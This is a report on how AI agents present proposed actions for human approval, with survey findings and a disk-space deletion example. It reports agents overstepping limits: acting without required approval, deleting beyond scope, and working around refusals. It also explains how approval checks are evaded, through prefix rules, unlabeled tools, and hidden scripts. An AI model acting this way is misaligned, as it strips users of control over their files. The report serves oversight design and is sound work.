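# How to present an AI agent's proposed actions so that people can judge them

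## What an approval request asks a person to judge

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) can act as well as write text. Developers connect the model to tools such as a file editor, a web browser, an email account, or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). To use a tool, the model writes a short structured message, called a tool call, that names the tool and supplies its inputs. A second program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which writes its next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, note that one session can include hundreds of these rounds, on the user's machine and with the user's privileges.

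The harness sits between the model and the machine, so it can stop before a call and ask somebody. An approval request is the message in which an agent asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. The reviewer is the person who reads the request and decides, usually the person who set the task. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a paper about a platform for scientific computing, places such requests on a three-level scale. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the agent does the work but waits for a yes or no before it submits a computing job or changes anything outside the user's project directories. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

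Any action has mechanics, which are how the agent carries it out (the command, tool call, arguments and changed lines), and consequences, which are what will be different afterwards, including what nobody can undo. The two can look very different. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user had asked it to replace one word in a file. The request was a small shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for the old and new words, while the consequence was one changed word in that file.

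Designers mostly choose among four formats for showing an action. A raw shell command is the exact text that the shell will run. A code diff shows the lines that a change adds to or removes from files. A structured preview shows an action's target, scope and expected effects in fixed fields, tables or pictures, sometimes with facts from a dry run, which simulates the action and reports what it would do. A natural-language explanation presents the action in ordinary prose. It can be a plain-language description, which tells the reviewer what the action does without arguing for it, or a rationale, which gives the agent's own reasons why the reviewer should allow it.

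### The reviewer's questions

Whatever the format of an approval request, the reviewer has to work out exactly what will run, what it will change, whether that is what the user asked for, and whether anyone can undo it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged, lost or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. The reports include problems related to each of these four questions.

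A single character can change what will run. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but did not mark the character as literal text, so the shell read it as the abbreviation for the user's home directory, and the command deleted that instead. The reviewer also needs to know what the action will change. In 42% of the cases with actual or demonstrated harm, the effects reached beyond the project the agent was working on, into system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords, and a reviewer who looks only at the project would miss them.

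Agents also do things nobody asked for. In 76 of the 290 reports, the model pursued a different goal from the user's (deleting files the user wanted archived, for instance), and in 50 it went beyond the scope of the task. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

Among the reported cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% ended in permanent loss of some or all of the data, 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. People presumably post about disasters more readily than about near misses, so these figures probably overstate how bad a typical mistake is.

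The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, has a checklist for anyone about to approve a command they did not write. Its questions about exact targets, broad wildcards and reversibility match the ones above. It adds questions about whether the command could print a password or key in its output, and whether the agent could first get the same information with a command that only reads. The checklist does not include whether the user asked for the action at all. That seems to be a gap, since an action can be precise, narrow and reversible and still be the wrong thing to do.

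### The disk-space example

The following case is invented. A user is short of disk space and asks an agent to free some by deleting old build output, meaning files that build tools generate from a project's source code and can generate again. The agent proposes this command:

```
find . -type d -name dist -prune -exec rm -rf {} +
```

The proposed action would delete 14 directories, 2.1 GB in all. The build tools can recreate 11 of them. The other 3 are under `vendor/`, where projects commonly keep copies of other people's code, and they contain files that somebody edited by hand. Version control (software, usually Git, that records a project's earlier states) ignores those files, and no other copies exist.

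So the reviewer should refuse the command as written. It does free disk space, and most of what it deletes is what the user had in mind, but it also deletes hand-edited files that are not old build output and that nobody could get back. The detail about version control is realistic, since Zhong and colleagues point out that Git leaves out files the user has told it to ignore, and that these are often the sensitive or large ones. A reviewer who thinks "it's all in Git anyway" would be wrong about the hand-edited files, even though Git does hold most of a typical project.

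A reviewer should approve the same command in a project where every `dist` directory is build output. But the reviewer can't tell from the command alone whether this is such a project.

### Two errors and three outcomes

A reviewer can go wrong by approving a harmful action or by refusing a good one. The unsafe approval rate is the share of actions deserving refusal that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable actions that they approve. A good request format keeps the unsafe rate low and the legitimate rate high.

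A reviewer can get a perfect unsafe approval rate or a perfect legitimate approval rate without judging any requests. Refusing everything brings the unsafe approval rate to zero but makes the agent useless, while approving everything brings the legitimate approval rate to 100%. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If one request in fifty is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time and stops nothing harmful. A test of how requests are presented therefore has to include both harmful and legitimate actions. For example, if a red warning banner on every request lowers both approval rates by the same amount, it has made reviewers more timid but no better at telling the two kinds of action apart. A test with only harmful actions would miss this.

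Refusing a good action wastes time and, more seriously, can lead people who are tired of obstruction to remove the safeguard. Anthropic documents that when a user of Claude Code answers No without a comment, the agent normally stops its turn. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, who turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. In that case a product setting blocked the action, not a person, but needless refusals by a cautious reviewer create the same temptation to turn off safeguards. Automatic approval was among the causes in 80 of the 290 reports, often through the setting that users call "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks for approval.

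Apart from the decision itself, a request affects what the reviewer understands and how sure the reviewer feels. These are separate outcomes:

- Comprehension is whether the reviewer can correctly state what the action will do and what it will change.
- Error detection is whether the reviewer notices that something is wrong with the action when something is.
- Confidence is how sure the reviewer is of the decision.

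In the disk-space example, comprehension, error detection and confidence can easily diverge. A programmer could explain every part of the command, know that it deletes each directory called `dist`, and still approve it because they had never heard of the hand-edited files. They would understand the command but miss the error. A colleague who cannot read the command at all might refuse it because `rm` looks frightening. That would be the right decision, but they would refuse the harmless version too. Both might feel certain. A designer who asks users only whether a request was clear, or whether they felt comfortable deciding, therefore learns about their confidence but very little about whether they understood the command or could spot an error.

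### What current agents ask, and whom

All of this assumes that the request reaches a person. To check how far that holds, Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial products between late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which drives a remote web browser), and two desktop agents, Claude Cowork and Codex. They set up each one in a clean environment and, where possible, granted it a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account made for the experiment or to one local folder. Then they gave it tasks, repeated the tasks under every available permission setting, and finally revoked the permissions to see whether that took effect.

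Four of the five at least sometimes relied on frequent requests to the user. ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest, requiring explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance. In agent mode, by contrast, they couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser, and the agent freely did things there that required permission in chat mode, such as opening Gmail.

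The Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. They found that with "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the call as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Only blocking the tool stopped it from creating drafts without asking. A draft does little harm by itself, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked. In Claude Cowork, a user who had allowed file deletion in a folder could not withdraw that permission from the session, and an old session still had it when reopened. Codex was more open about automatic review, with a visible switch that was off by default, but the switch covered every tool in the session.

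These are observations of closed products on a few tasks, and Michael and Roesner warn that the products change fast and may behave differently between runs. The finding about email drafts is firmer than most because they reproduced it at least three times across June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

The makers of coding agents publish the rules for when an approval request appears. The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (as of September 2026), OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026) and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* (November 2026), which covers the Copilot agent in the code editor VS Code.

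| Product and setting | What runs without a request to the user | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Reading files | The user |
| Claude Code, auto mode (the usual starting mode on Pro, Max and Team plans) | Nearly everything, with background safety checks | A second model, the classifier |
| Codex, Auto preset | Reading, editing and running commands inside the working directory | The user, or a reviewer agent if the user opts in |
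| VS Code Copilot, Manual permissions (the default) | Common read-only commands and whatever the user has already approved | The user |
| VS Code Copilot, Assisted permissions | Calls that a language model acting as judge approves | The user |

Under these rules, the products would handle the disk-space command differently. Claude Code in Manual mode would ask for approval, even if the user had earlier allowed `find` commands in general, because Anthropic excludes the forms of `find` that delete files or launch other programs. In auto mode, the classifier would decide. By OpenAI's description, Codex in its Auto preset would run the command without asking, since all 14 directories are inside the project. Microsoft lists `rm` among the commands that need approval by default, but here `rm` is inside a `find` command, and Microsoft cautions that its detection may miss some subcommands. Google's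 *Manage agent permissions* describes a similar pattern for the agent in Android Studio, which runs common commands such as `ls` and `grep` without asking and otherwise offers a choice between Allow and Always allow.

Outside the shell, a label can determine whether an approval request appears. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting tools to language models, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It also lets a tool's supplier attach annotations describing how the tool behaves, and requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless the supplier is trusted. OpenAI's Codex always requires approval for calls to tools annotated as "destructive". This protects users when suppliers label their tools honestly, but a destructive tool without the label may not trigger a request.

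An approval request mostly shows the reviewer what operation the agent wants to run, with little about its effects. Anthropic's sample request from Claude Code has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a notice that the command requires approval, and four possible answers, one of which approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. It doesn't list the files the command will touch. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* advises the reviewer to check the tool's inputs and the command, file or destination before choosing Allow Once or Skip. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. Even careful reviewers can lack information they need. Zhong and colleagues trace 31 of their 290 reports partly to requests that displayed a command but not its effects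 on files. If the disk-space command were presented with the fields in Anthropic's sample, the reviewer would see the `find` line and a few words of description, but would have to discover the three directories under `vendor/` on their own.

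## What reviewers read and what they need to know

Many reviewers read only part of an approval request, so a designer has to decide where to put a fact such as the three directories under `vendor/`. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, 31.8% that they check the named file, 25.2% that they focus on the command or title, and 20.6% that they approve by default. The figures total well over 100%, so some people evidently chose several answers, as someone who skims most requests but still checks the file name might.

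How closely people read also depends on the request. In the same survey, 76.6% said they read more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. A third had become less careful over time.

These answers suggest that many reviewers first decide at a glance whether a request is routine, and read the rest only if something stands out. Little would stand out in the disk-space example, because the user expects the agent to delete build output, the location is the user's own project, and a programmer has probably seen `rm -rf` many times. The fact that should make the reviewer stop has to be visible at that first glance.

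Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe similar shortcuts at a later stage, when developers review work that an agent has finished. They interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers relied on four rules of thumb:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did.
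- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over outputs and summaries, expecting problems to be visible.
- They trusted the agent on matters they did not know well. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as sensible ways to cope with more output than anyone can check. A reviewer who brings the same habits to an approval request takes a bigger risk, since the action may be irreversible and there are no test results yet. Someone who has agreed to the plan "delete old build output" will probably see the `find` command as the next step and not ask whether it does more. A designer also can't assume that the reviewer has followed the agent's work up to that point. The developers rarely watched an agent as it ran, perhaps because they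 gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

### What decides the answer

Salerno and colleagues found that whether people say they would allow an action depends largely on its scope, its risk, and how well it fits the task. People were more likely to grant access with clear bounds, such as a single file or folder (81.3%). They were more comfortable with read-only access (98.1%) and less willing to let an agent delete files (69.2%). Many would never grant administrator rights (56.1%) or give an agent sensitive data (61.7%). People were also less likely to approve a request that did not match what they had asked for (67.3%).

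The evidence on reversibility is more limited and comes mostly from interviews. One interviewee was wary of deletions and relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request show whether the user can undo the action, and how.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only about a third stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command or modify a file it should not touch, though this may just be because misunderstandings happen more often. Even so, a request that shows a command without the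 instruction it is supposed to serve leaves out what developers need to check for the problems they most often have to correct.

Reviewers' sense of risk only partly matches the record of actual harm. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agents doing harm, or of attacks that would cause it. Of these, 39% involved deletion, 17% involved leaked secrets, and 44% involved writing, such as replacing source files with placeholder text or cutting files to zero bytes. An edit can destroy as much as a deletion, even though "edit this file" sounds milder than "delete this file". If a request only labels an action as a write, the reviewer can't tell from it whether existing content will survive.

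### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked developers how closely they reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved each of seven types of action, from reading secrets to accessing the internet, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, though the sample is too small to rule out a real difference.

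Developers who knew of risks did not review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. Designers therefore have little reason to expect much from a general reminder that agents can be dangerous.

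One review habit did go with more care. Developers who inspect diffs when they review code less often gave unexamined approval to four types of action:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or proprietary data
- changing deployment, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

The strongest of the four correlations was −0.329 on a scale from −1 to 1. If you compare a random developer who inspects diffs with a random one who does not, the second is 33 percentage points more likely than the first to be the one who reports more unexamined approval. This is a moderate difference, and the two groups overlap a lot.

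Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the developer something concrete to check, but they do not claim that diffs cause the extra care. A conscientious person may both use diffs and take more care. The survey was done only once, so it cannot show which habit came first. It also covered diffs in code review, not what the approval requests displayed. Reading a secrets file changes no lines, so its diff would be empty, yet the correlation holds for that action too. General conscientiousness explains this more easily than anything shown in a diff.

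In another result, developers who consulted documentation during code review were *more* likely to approve reading secrets without a close look, but it would be odd to conclude that documentation makes people careless. To find out whether diffs help, an experimenter would have to randomly assign reviewers to see the same requests with or without them. Wu and colleagues themselves only hypothesize that previews of an action's effects improve decisions, and they leave the test to others.

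### Why a high approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports 97% and takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. They may well do so, but neither percentage shows it. Anthropic itself says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which careful reviewers would also accept.

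Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests. In the first reviewer's set, 70 deserve refusal, and the reviewer refuses exactly those. In the second reviewer's set, only 10 deserve refusal, but this reviewer refuses 70 at random and so lets through about 9 of the 10. Both have an approval rate of 93%. In general,

approval rate = (1 − *p*) × *L* + *p* × *U*

where *p* is the share of requests that deserve refusal, *L* is the legitimate approval rate and *U* is the unsafe approval rate. Anthropic's figure gives the left-hand side, and many combinations of the three unknowns on the right would produce it.

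Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, separated *L* from *U* by deciding in advance which actions the task required. People from outside the software industry went through a simulated day in which an assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went beyond it. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the others. Their overall approval rate was about 73%, which would look fairly strict on its own.

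The participants saw plain descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved, so poor wording is unlikely to explain all of the 40.3%. Some participants may have liked the proposed action. Almost nine in ten approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only about one in five let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. Yan therefore distinguishes between whether the task authorised an action and whether the person wants it. Accepting a helpful extra is not necessarily an error, but that is harder to say of the 35% who let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

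Anthropic's later post has more direct evidence of inattention. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These are poor results, but the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic published the study to justify making automatic review the default. The post also omits how many harmless prompts the same testers refused.

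The same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. So people who approve nearly every command still reject other proposals. But users may reject a plan just to have one step revised, so the comparison doesn't show that they would refuse more commands if permission requests looked more like plans.

### What self-reports can and cannot support

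The surveys rely on what people say they do, and these self-reports aren't always consistent. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. While 73.0% believed they fully understood what agents do, almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues point out that people usually overestimate their understanding. In Yan's experiment, participants who set their own rules in advance felt as much in control as those who decided every action, even though they let through more of the actions that went beyond the task.

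The 61% that Wu and colleagues report measures a habit, not a rate of mistakes. They note that approving without close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk, and that they did not ask which commands developers had approved in advance. Both surveys also relied on volunteers, who may care more about agents than other users do.

Self-reports are still useful for deciding what to include in a request. They show which facts people look for and which would change their minds, but not whether people given those facts would detect an error.

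### Facts that a request should contain

Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a person can oversee an agent only if they know enough about the system, can see what it does, can control it, and have enough time to intervene. Without these conditions, they call an approval prompt nominal oversight. An approval request can provide some of what the reviewer lacks.

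Reviewers need to know what the agent guessed. In one incident that Anthropic recorded internally, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval request that gave only the job's name would have looked precise, but the reviewer would also have needed to know that the agent chose the job because its name was similar.

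Reviewers also need to know what each answer covers. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether that approach was consistent with the refusals. A person who refuses may object to one command or to the whole idea, so the request should make clear which of these a refusal will rule out.

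The checklist below includes both, though nobody has tested it as a whole. It specifies what a request should cover but not how long it should be, so a request to read one harmless file can cover every item in a line or two. Longer requests should start with whatever would make the reviewer refuse, because many people skim.

| Fact | Finding that supports it | In the disk-space example |
|---|---|---|
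| The operation, including whether existing content will survive | 76.6% look harder at writes, deletions and privilege requests (Salerno and colleagues); writing caused more of the reported harm than deletion (Zhong and colleagues) | Deletes directories and everything in them |
| The exact targets, with their number and location | 31.8% check the named file, and 81.3% are more willing to grant access with clear bounds (Salerno and colleagues) | 14 directories, 2.1 GB, all inside the project, 3 of them under `vendor/` |
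| The user's instruction, and anything that goes beyond it | 51% have stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested (Wu and colleagues) | The user asked to delete old build output; 3 directories also hold hand-edited files |
| Details that the agent chose or guessed | An agent picked a job to delete by the similarity of its name (Anthropic) | The agent assumed that every directory named `dist` is build output |
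| Whether anyone can undo the action, and how | 19% of answers about granting more autonomy mentioned undoing mistakes or limiting their damage (Wu and colleagues) | Build tools can recreate 11 directories; the hand-edited files in the other 3 have no other copy |
| Any secrets, personal data or administrator rights involved, and where data will go | 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights (Salerno and colleagues) | None; no data leaves the machine |
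| What "yes" and "no" each cover | An agent carried on by another route after several refusals (Salerno and colleagues) | "Yes" allows this command once; "no" also rules out deleting the same directories another way |

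## Showing the raw shell command

Reviewers see raw commands and tool calls more often than any other format. In a survey of 15 agent systems, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most ask the user to approve individual commands or calls rather than whole plans or sets of changes.

The request shows exactly the text the shell will run, including every option and file name the agent supplied, so the agent cannot soften or misdescribe the command. A reviewer can look the command up, show it to a colleague, or compare it later with a log of what ran.

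Descriptions lose some of this detail even when the writer has no reason to hide anything. *NL2Bash* (2018) pairs commands for Bash, a widely used shell, with English descriptions written by Bash programmers. Two freelancers checked 100 pairs that other people had written and found errors in 15. In 8 of those, the writer had misread or left out an option or symbol, or had missed a syntax error, often in a medium-length command. These errors are a reason not to replace the command with a description, but they also count against showing the raw command, since someone who misreads a command while describing it could presumably misread it while approving it.

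### How a shell turns text into effects

Before starting a program, the shell uses facts about the machine to rewrite the line the agent typed. The reviewer has to do the same rewriting mentally, usually without those facts.

A wildcard is a pattern that stands for file names. Given `rm *.log`, the shell finds every name in the directory that ends in `.log` and passes those names to `rm`, which deletes the files. The request shows the pattern but not the matching names. An extra space can also change what a command deletes. `rm -rf build*` deletes everything whose name starts with "build", while `rm -rf build *` deletes `build` and nearly everything else in the directory. Wildcards also work differently on different systems, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Glob Ecosystem* (2026) reports problems when people move scripts between Unix-like systems and Windows.

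The shell replaces a variable such as `$BUILD_DIR` with its stored value. If the variable is unset, Bash normally replaces it with nothing and runs the command anyway, so `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete every file on the machine that the user has permission to delete. Quotation marks determine whether the shell treats a space as part of a name or as a separator between two names. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a command with malformed quoting wiped an entire drive.

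Command substitution, written `$(...)`, runs one command and inserts its output into another. In `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)`, the inner command finds the processes using network port 3000, and `kill` ends them. Developers use this to stop a web server that has hung. But the text doesn't show which processes will be ended, and they can include a browser that has a page from that server open.

Redirection sends a program's output to a file. The symbol `>` replaces the file's contents, while `>>` adds to the end, so `cat` and `echo`, which normally just print text, can overwrite files. The security blogger shmulc points out that some programs can do so without any `>`. `sort` has an `-o` option for writing to a file, and `uniq` writes its output to a second file if one is named. A pipe, written `|`, passes one program's output to another as input. If a command downloads a file with `curl` and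 pipes it to `sh`, the shell runs the downloaded code, none of which appears in the request.

Many commands also depend on the current directory. `rm -rf dist/` deletes a different directory in each project, and a chain of commands can change directory halfway through. `cd build && rm -rf *` clears out `build`, or does nothing if `build` does not exist, because `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds. With a semicolon instead, `rm` runs either way, so if `build` is missing, it clears out the directory the agent started in.

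### Commands that call other code

Even a reviewer who gets all of this right can't tell what a script will do from its name. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove build files and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions in a file called a Makefile. The same command deletes only `build/` in one project but deletes the source code and Git history in another, because their Makefiles define `clean` differently.

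Ordinary development commands often run code in this way. As shmulc explains, `npm install`, which adds packages to a JavaScript project, may run scripts from the packages' authors, and `git commit` may run hooks, which are small programs stored in the project's `.git` directory.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters for automated approvers. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command calls a tool that deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command, but harmless code inside the tool. Approvers that relied on text blocked the dangerous commands and their safe twins alike. A person who sees only the command can't tell the two apart either, because it is the same in both.

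Permission rules based on the start of a command have the same weakness. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a rule covers any Python program, including one the agent has just written. Anthropic regards such rules as practically equivalent to allowing any shell command. The Codex request reproduced by Zhong and colleagues, for a one-word edit, also let the user tell Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, which can edit any file the user can change.

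### The disk-space command, piece by piece

The disk-space command calls no scripts and contains no variables or pipes, so it is easier to read than many.

```
find . -type d -name dist -prune -exec rm -rf {} +
```

| Part | What it does | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Searches a directory and everything below it | |
| `.` | Starts in the current directory | Which directory that is |
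| `-type d` | Keeps only directories | |
| `-name dist` | Keeps only those named exactly `dist`, at any depth | How many there are, where they are and what they contain |
| `-prune` | Stops `find` from searching inside a directory that it has matched | |
| `-exec` | Runs the program that follows on the matches | |
| `rm -rf` | Deletes them and everything in them, without asking | Whether other copies exist |
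| `{}` | Stands for the paths that `find` has found | The 14 paths |
| `+` | Passes many paths to `rm` at once | |

Programmers often use `-prune` to exclude a directory from a search, so someone skimming the command could wrongly think that `find` will skip the `dist` directories. Here, `-prune` only stops `find` from searching inside the `dist` directories that `rm` is about to delete.

An expert can explain every part of this line and still not know which paths `{}` will stand for, because the command doesn't list them. The reviewer can easily get the list by removing everything from `-exec` onwards and running the rest, which makes `find` print the 14 paths without deleting anything. Three of them are under `vendor/`, which should make the reviewer suspicious. But the list doesn't show that somebody edited files there by hand, or that Git ignores those files. To learn that, the reviewer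 would have to check with Git, look at when the files last changed, or ask someone who knows the project.

### What the 290 reports can show

Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. At least 6 reports belong to both groups.

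Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, which left 290 reports. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs, and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports, a demonstrated attack in 49, and a flaw with no demonstrated harm in 83. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define the categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels by hand.

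This method can reveal what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often. Nobody knows how many requests reviewers read and handled correctly, and people seldom file an issue about a command they refused, so the 31 reports don't show that raw commands mislead reviewers 11% of the time. The counts also don't show which product is more dangerous. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but a product with more users or a busy public issue tracker will collect more reports even if it is no more dangerous.

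There is also some risk of hindsight bias, because a request looks less informative once you know what the command destroyed. Still, careless reading alone is unlikely to explain these examples. Some were long one-liners that are difficult to interpret. Another, `python3 setup.py`, was short and looked routine, but approving it gave permission for whatever code was in the script.

### A game about approving commands

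scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which the player supervises a coding agent and has 60 seconds to approve or deny its commands. A log of the agent's recent activity appears above each request, and a wrong answer costs points and freezes the game for a couple of seconds. The data cover about 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. That is roughly ten decisions per game, or six seconds each.

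The average player missed about one threat in three, but the rate varied a lot by type. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, and 35.0% of those that went beyond the agent's proper scope, such as printing the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials. They also made many mistakes in the other direction:

| Command | How the game classified it | Players who got it wrong |
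|---|---|---|
| `npm run analyze` | Threat | 64.7% approved it |
| `cat ~/.zshrc` | Threat | 45.9% approved it |
| `rm -rf dist/` | Safe | 45% blocked it |
| `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` | Safe | 43% blocked it |

The command `cat ~/.zshrc` prints a shell settings file. Some developers keep secret keys in that file and others don't, so whether printing it is safe depends on the machine. Players had no way to find out, so it isn't surprising that they split almost evenly on whether to allow it. The game's author accepts this objection. The result for `rm -rf dist/` is more relevant to the disk-space example, because almost half the players refused to let the agent clear ordinary build output. Many were probably reacting to how alarming the command looked.

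`npm run analyze` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` file lists under the name "analyze". In the game, that command sent data to an outside server, and players could read the command in the log above the request. Most approved the request anyway. Players missed 52.5% of the attacks that used three commands of this kind, compared with 28.4% of the other attacks that tried to send data out. The author suspects that players didn't read the log closely, which seems likely with six seconds per decision.

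These figures don't show how people perform at work. The players chose to take part, and anyone could play repeatedly. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the post that introduced the game, mentions forged scores, including one from a player who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute. Players had no task of their own, no knowledge of the project and no files to lose. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work, and players knew to look for them. Both should make people more suspicious than usual, but the time pressure should make them more careless. Anthropic's paid testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring, did far worse than the players.

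The comparisons between commands are more useful than the overall rate, because every command appeared under the same artificial conditions. Players did best when the danger was visible in the command itself, and worst when it was in a script that the command called.

### How well people predict what a command will do

Few controlled studies address this question. The closest are more than thirty years old, and their main results are about writing commands rather than reading them.

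Doane, Pellegrino and Klatzky (1990), in *Expertise in a Computer Operating System*, tested people with different levels of experience of UNIX, the operating system that today's common shells descend from. Only the experts could write composite commands, which join simple commands with pipes or redirection, though the others knew the simple commands. Doane, Kintsch and Polson, in *Action Planning*, report that even the novices had an average of 8 months' experience, compared with 2 years for the intermediate group and 5 years for the experts, and that all of them had taken a course that taught pipes.

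A later experiment looked at what the less experienced users were missing. In *Action Planning* (a different paper with the same main title), Doane, McNamara and colleagues (1991) asked 22 students to write composite commands and gave them a series of hints whenever they got one wrong. Hints about the right commands and symbols helped the less experienced students, but they also needed help with the order. The researchers attribute this to memory load, because a person writing such a command has to keep track of what each step produces and where the output goes next. Someone reading a pipeline has to keep track of the same things, so inexperienced reviewers plausibly struggle for the same reason. But reading a command is usually easier than writing one, and these results don't show how much easier.

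Two recent studies did not measure how well people understand raw shell commands. *RACONTEUR* (2024) presents a tool that explains shell commands. In its user study, participants rated explanations of 20 malicious and 20 benign commands from 1 to 5, but these ratings don't measure how well they would have understood the commands alone. *ShellVis* (2026) presents a tool that runs a shell script in an isolated environment as the programmer writes it. Seven people with 1 to 20 years of shell experience tried it, and the questions were about how they used the feedback. Designers therefore have no reliable figure for how often experts, let alone novices, correctly predict a command's effects, and it would be unwise to assume that developers can do so just by reading the command.

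### Keeping the value of the raw command

Several additions make a raw command easier to judge without changing its text. They follow from how shells work and from the failures above, but nobody seems to have tested them together. The harness should gather the added facts itself, because a list of paths written by the agent may contain the same mistake as the command.

The request should show the full command. If a long command runs off the edge of the box, the reviewer may see a harmless start and miss a deletion after `&&`. Long chains are easier to read with each command on its own line, but the original text should also be available. The harness should also show control characters as visible text, since a terminal might otherwise interpret them and change what the reviewer sees.

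The working directory belongs next to the command, along with the actual paths that `.`, `~`, wildcards and variables stand for. In the disk-space example, a request could look like this:

```
Directory:  /home/ana/shop
Command:    find . -type d -name dist -prune -exec rm -rf {} +
Deletes:    rm -rf (does not ask, does not use the recycle bin)
{} is now:  vendor/charts/dist    vendor/editor/dist   vendor/maps/dist
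            apps/admin/dist       apps/help/dist       apps/store/dist
            packages/api/dist     packages/cart/dist   packages/forms/dist
            packages/icons/dist   packages/login/dist  packages/mail/dist
            packages/search/dist  packages/ui/dist
```

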